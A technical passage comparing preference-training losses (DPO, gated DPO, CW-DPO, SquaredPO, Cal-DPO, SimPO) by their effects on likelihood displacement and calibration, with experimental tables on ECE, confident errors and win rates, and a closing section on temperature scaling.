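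The gate also keeps the gradient weight from shrinking as quickly when the rejected response becomes less likely. Suppose the rejected response's log-probability has fallen by 50 nats, the preferred one's hasn't changed, and β is 0.1. DPO's margin is 5 and its weight is 0.0067. With a gate of 0.1, the margin is only 0.5 and the weight is 0.38, so the preferred response gets a push 56 times as strong. The rejected response gets a tenth of that weight, 0.038, which is still more than the 0.0067 it gets under DPO. Mouiche and Bahi describe the sustained push on the preferred response as a second benefit of the method.

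One experiment compared several losses on Pythia-410M, a small language model, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The changes below are in nats, relative to the checkpoint before preference training. The gate is the version based on the average.

| Loss | Gap | Preferred response | Rejected response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.5 | −11.9 | −26.4 | −27.6 |
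| IPO | +8.5 | −1.0 | −9.4 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +7.8 | +1.0 | −6.7 | −3.0 |
| Gated DPO | +8.5 | +1.2 | −7.3 | −1.4 |

Under DPO, the greedy output gained 5.9 nats while every other response in the comparison lost probability. The alternatives reduced those probabilities much less, but they produced a smaller gap between preferred and rejected responses. Stopping DPO when its gap reached 8.5 nats would have been a useful control. The comparison between IPO and gated DPO is fairer because their gaps are the same, and gated DPO better preserved the probability of both the preferred and the unrelated responses.

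Larger models gave mixed results. With LLaMA-7B on the same dataset, DPO lowered the log-probability of the preferred response by only 0.06 nats. The rejected response fell by only 0.88 nats, so the gap between them changed by less than one nat. The small drop in the preferred response may therefore mean that the training was too weak to cause squeezing, not that the model resists it. With Qwen1.5-7B, the preferred response fell by 6.2 nats.

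In a test of output quality on only 30 prompts, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 chose the gated versions over their ungated counterparts in 52 to 69 per cent of comparisons. Mouiche and Bahi's main results cover log-probabilities and win rates, not calibration. Their method requires tuning a threshold, since they found its best value varied with the model and dataset.

### A calibration test with captions

*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* proposes a similar method for models that process images and text, and does measure calibration. Its Cooling-Weighted DPO (CW-DPO) multiplies the rejected log-ratio by

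$$w_c = \sigma\Big(\frac{\bar\ell - \ell_{\text{floor}}}{\tau}\Big)$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the rejected response's average log-probability per token, $\ell_{\text{floor}}$ is the level at which the weight is one half, and τ sets how abruptly it falls. A first stage of supervised fine-tuning prepares the model by also using rejected responses.

The paper describes that first stage as keeping the model from suppressing rejected responses too much, but the formula penalises the model when those responses are too likely. This discrepancy doesn't favour either loss in the calibration test, because both runs start from the same model produced by the first stage.

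In that test, DPO and CW-DPO trained on the same 10,000 simple image-caption examples, with another 1,000 used to measure changes. The DPO model often put more than 80 per cent of the probability on the top token, and its ECE rose from about 0.12 to 0.25. The CW-DPO model put 50 to 60 per cent on the top token, and its ECE stayed between 0.08 and 0.10. This is the most direct evidence among the comparisons here that DPO can damage calibration and that changing the weight can prevent this.

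The paper offers the rise from 0.12 to 0.25 as an example and doesn't report the spread over repeated runs. It also doesn't explain what counts as a correct prediction when many captions would suit the same picture. If only the reference caption's wording counts, a model could get a high ECE for being confident in another good wording. CW-DPO also moved the output distribution only about a third as far as DPO did, so stopping DPO earlier or using a larger β might have prevented some of the same damage.

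The results on caption quality suggest that the smoothed first stage contributes more than the adaptive weight, although the paper credits the weight with most of its gains. Replacing the weight with a constant lowered CIDEr, a score for similarity to human captions, from 142.6 to 141.5. Removing the smoothed first stage lowered it to 137.6. No similar comparison exists for ECE. CW-DPO also requires an additional training stage and more settings to tune.

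### Anchors for individual probabilities

A more direct remedy for displacement is a loss that depends on each response's probability as well as on the gap. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) derives such a loss by replacing the KL penalty. The KL penalty averages $t\log t$ over responses, where $t$ is a response's probability divided by its probability under the reference model. This function is lowest at $t = 0.37$, so minimizing it on its own would make a response less likely than it was under the reference model.

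That would be harmless if the penalty covered every response, because the probabilities can't all fall at once. But Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss stays the same if the penalty covers only the responses in the dataset. The optimum of this restricted problem gives every response in the dataset at most 37 per cent of its original probability, provided some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. Their loss, SquaredPO, uses $(\log t)^2/2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. They prove that a minimum at 1 or above is necessary to avoid displacement, but not that it is sufficient.

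SquaredPO's implicit reward is $\beta\,(\log t)/t$ instead of $\beta\log t$, which makes a large difference once a response becomes rare:

| Probability relative to the reference model, $t$ | DPO reward divided by β | SquaredPO reward divided by β |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.23 |
| 2.72 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | −2.3 | −23 |
| 0.01 | −4.6 | −461 |

A preferred response that becomes ten times less likely therefore reduces the margin by ten times as much as it would under DPO. The reward also peaks at $t = 2.72$, so the loss discourages raising $t$ for a preferred response much beyond that value.

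Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts for four epochs with β = 0.01. With DPO, 99.63 per cent of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch kept losing probability in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, 4.21 per cent did. Preferred responses still lost probability on average with SquaredPO, but far less than with DPO.

GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model:

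| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse, but its win rate of close to 50 per cent means it hardly improved on the starting model. The table of rewards suggests why it was so stable. At β = 0.01, making the rejected response 100 times less likely produces a SquaredPO margin of 4.6 and reduces the sigmoid weight to 0.01. DPO needs a gap of about 460 nats to reach the same weight, so the same β allows it to move roughly a hundred times as far. A comparison with DPO at a larger β would show how much of the benefit comes from the new shape of the penalty. Pipano and colleagues' main experiments measure displacement and response quality, not calibration.

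Cal-DPO, which appeared in the Pythia comparison, pulls each response's implicit reward towards a fixed target. If both responses become less likely by the same factor, the gap between their rewards stays the same, but the preferred response's reward moves further from its target, so the loss rises. In Mouiche and Bahi's test, this was enough to make the preferred response more likely without a gate. The "calibration" in the name refers to the scale of the rewards, not to whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy, which the test did not measure.

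Developers can also add a supervised term for the preferred response, as Yuan did. With $w = \beta\,\sigma(-m)$ for DPO's push and λ for the strength of the added term, the change in the preferred response's log-probability after a small step is proportional to

$$(w+\lambda)\,\|g_w\|^2 - w\,g_w\!\cdot g_l$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are the gradients of the two log-probabilities. As the margin grows, $w$ shrinks but λ doesn't, so the supervised term increasingly dominates. It can therefore stop displacement late in training even if it is too weak to do so at the start.

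This does little to stop the rejected response from becoming extremely unlikely, as Yuan's runs showed. It could also make overconfidence worse, since supervised fine-tuning on answer letters alone made a model overconfident in He and colleagues' experiment. Yuan's runs did not test this possibility.

SimPO removes the reference model from the loss entirely. When Huang and colleagues trained a model with SimPO for one epoch on the same pairs, it made 1,687 confident errors and had an ECE of 0.390, compared with 1,641 and 0.378 for the corresponding DPO run. SimPO's accuracy was 1.7 points lower, which is enough to explain its higher ECE even if average confidence did not increase.

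### Choosing β and the number of epochs

Developers can limit DPO's movement without a new loss. Huang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct for one epoch at three values of β. These figures come from the set of results in which the starting checkpoint and the one-epoch runs have similar ECEs:

| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 1,615 | 47.8% | 0.357 |
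| DPO, β = 0.2 | 1,595 | 47.4% | 0.370 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 1,630 | 47.2% | 0.377 |
| DPO, β = 0.05 | 1,701 | 46.8% | 0.389 |
| Capped margin, β = 0.2 | 1,593 | 47.6% | 0.362 |

DPO raised the ECE by 1.3 to 3.2 points, with the largest increase at the smallest β. If ECE again equals average confidence minus accuracy, about two thirds of each increase came from higher confidence and the rest from more wrong answers. In this test, DPO made the model more overconfident, but most of the overconfidence came from earlier training, since the starting checkpoint's ECE was already 0.357, more than ten times the largest increase.

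Raising β to 0.2 also reduced the number of confident errors to the capped model's level, without requiring a new loss. The capped model still had slightly lower ECE. Its results barely changed with β, which would be useful to developers who can't try several values.

The number of epochs had a larger effect. In the ten-epoch experiment, most of the damage came after the first epoch, and Pipano and colleagues' DPO model fell below its starting point between the first and second epochs. Stopping earlier saves computation, but a model trained too briefly may not learn the intended preferences. Even one epoch can be too long, since quality in Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs sometimes peaked after a quarter of an epoch.

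The training data also affect the results. A one-epoch DPO run on pairs from Anthropic's dataset had a peak margin of 9.0 on its training pairs, compared with 36.7 for the run on UltraFeedback. It still made more confident errors (1,718 compared with 1,630), but its ECE was lower (0.362 compared with 0.377). A large training margin is therefore a poor predictor of confident errors when the datasets differ, and the number of confident errors and the ECE can move in opposite directions.

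### Repairs after training

Developers who already have an overconfident model can try to correct its probabilities without repeating DPO. The simplest method is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues found effective for image classifiers. It divides all the logits by one number, $T$, before the softmax:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution. If a model gives four answer letters probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, a temperature of 2 lowers the first to 0.64. The letters keep the same ranking, so the model's answer and its accuracy don't change. Developers choose $T$ by minimising the loss on a set of questions with known answers, which takes much less computation than training the network.

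Xiao and colleagues reduced Tülu 3's ECE from 0.195 to 0.113 with temperature scaling, and to 0.024 with their own method, calibration-aware fine-tuning. Their method trains the model further on knowledge from the domains where it needs to be calibrated, which can change its answers as well as its confidence. It also requires labelled questions and another training run.

These experiments measure calibration directly, but they use multiple-choice questions, and Xiao and colleagues tested their own method against the simpler alternative. A low overall ECE can also hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.9 in two subjects with equally many questions, but is right 90 per cent of the time in one and 50 per cent in the other. A temperature that lowers its confidence to 0.7 in both gives an overall ECE of zero, yet the confidence is now 0.2 too low in the first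 subject and 0.2 too high in the second.

Temperature scaling is harder to apply to longer answers, where each token has its own softmax and many wordings can express the same claim. Sampling text at the chosen temperature would also change what the model writes. Developers can avoid this by applying the temperature only when they compute confidence, but then the text can sound as certain as before.
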